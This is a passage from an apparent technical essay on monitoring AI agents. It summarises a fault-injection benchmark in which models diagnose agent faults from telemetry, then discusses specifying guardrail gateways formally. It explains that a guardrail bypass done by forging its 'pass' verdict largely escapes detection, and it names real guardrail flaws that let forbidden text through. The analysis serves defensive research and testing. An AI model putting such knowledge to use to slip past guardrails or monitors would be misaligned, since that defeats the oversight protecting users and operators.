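These monitors check explicit rules. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could diagnose faults in AI agents without such rules, using only telemetry, the record of each step's timing, status, inputs and outputs. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five applications in which several agents work together and call tools. One application writes database queries, and another evaluates job candidates.

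The researchers intercepted the agents' exchanges with tools, models, guardrails and other agents, and introduced ten types of fault. They ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each type of fault, which produced 275 records. They removed all signs of the injection from the records and gave each one to a language model, which ranked the possible diagnoses, including "no fault".

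The best of the five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the correct fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It located the faulty component in 31% of the runs to which this applied, and got both the type and the location right in 22%. The table shows how often the correct fault was among its top three diagnoses:

| Class | Fault | Correct in top three, out of 25 |
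|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Availability | Request to another agent times out | 23 |
| Performance | Tool responds about 15 seconds late | 11 |
| Performance | Another agent responds about 15 seconds late | 7 |
| Control and routing | Agent repeats the same tool call | 2 |
| Control and routing | Call goes to the wrong tool | 3 |
| Control and routing | Task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
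| Data and policy | Oversized response fills the model's context | 0 |
| Data and policy | Tool's output is corrupted | 4 |
| Data and policy | Guardrail is bypassed | 1 |

Choosing three of the 11 options at random would include the right one about seven times out of 25. The model recognised 22 of the 25 fault-free runs, so it did not just report a fault in every run. Its main weakness was missing faults that produced no error message. Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen and DeepSeek models, so the strongest current models may do better.

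To bypass a guardrail, the researchers replaced its verdict with "pass". The models usually diagnosed no fault, because a forged "pass" looks the same as a real one to anyone who doesn't know that the guardrail should have blocked the request. Giving the models a fault-free run of the same input for comparison helped with some faults, but not with bypassed guardrails. It raised one model's detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points.

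Zhang and colleagues define a bypass as letting through a request that the guardrail should have blocked. But they also explain that the guardrail returns "pass" on a harmless input even without the fault. If some of the inputs were harmless, the fault only replaced "pass" with "pass" on those inputs, much like an equivalent mutant, and no detector could have found it from the verdict. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well models detect real bypasses. A fairer test would use requests that the working guardrail blocks.

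Simple rules might find some of the other faults more reliably. The benchmark's check for repeated calls requires only that at least three have the same tool and input, yet the best model put this fault in its top three only twice. Zhang and colleagues did not test a rule-based detector, which would need some exceptions because one record contained 1,591 identical polls by the agents' software framework.

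### What carries over to guardrails

Many of the rules for an AI agent are as precise as those in Cedar or Copilot. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes writing them as contracts that software can check against a record of the agent's actions. One contract lists the actions each agent may take. Another requires a verification step shortly before any tool call with side effects. Shaw likewise specified Oathpost's permissions, argument limits and audit records precisely enough to compare them automatically.

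A guardrail's routing can be specified just as exactly, even if its classifier can't. CopilotVerifier's treatment of decimal arithmetic suggests how. Developers could treat the classifier J as an unknown function and require, for every J and every response r,

delivered(r) ⇒ J(r) = allow

This rule suits a guardrail that checks whole responses and fails closed, but it doesn't specify which responses J should allow. A developer could write a small model of the gateway that follows the rule and compare it with the real gateway on randomly generated configurations and verdicts. The LiteLLM guardrails that skipped ordinary responses would break the rule, as would the NeMo Guardrails check that found forbidden text but let it through. As with Cedar, the tests would miss faults on any route that the generator left out.

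When a language model judges whether a response is harmful, there is no definition of the correct verdict for every possible text. Paduraru and colleagues face a similar problem with factual claims. They define the rate of unsupported claims as the share of an agent's claims that lack sufficient evidence, but leave "a chosen verifier", which may itself be a language model, to decide what is sufficient. Two verifiers could therefore give different rates for the same answer, even though the formula is exact. Researchers can estimate a judge's error rate on similar texts by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample, but this doesn't prove that the judge is correct on all texts.
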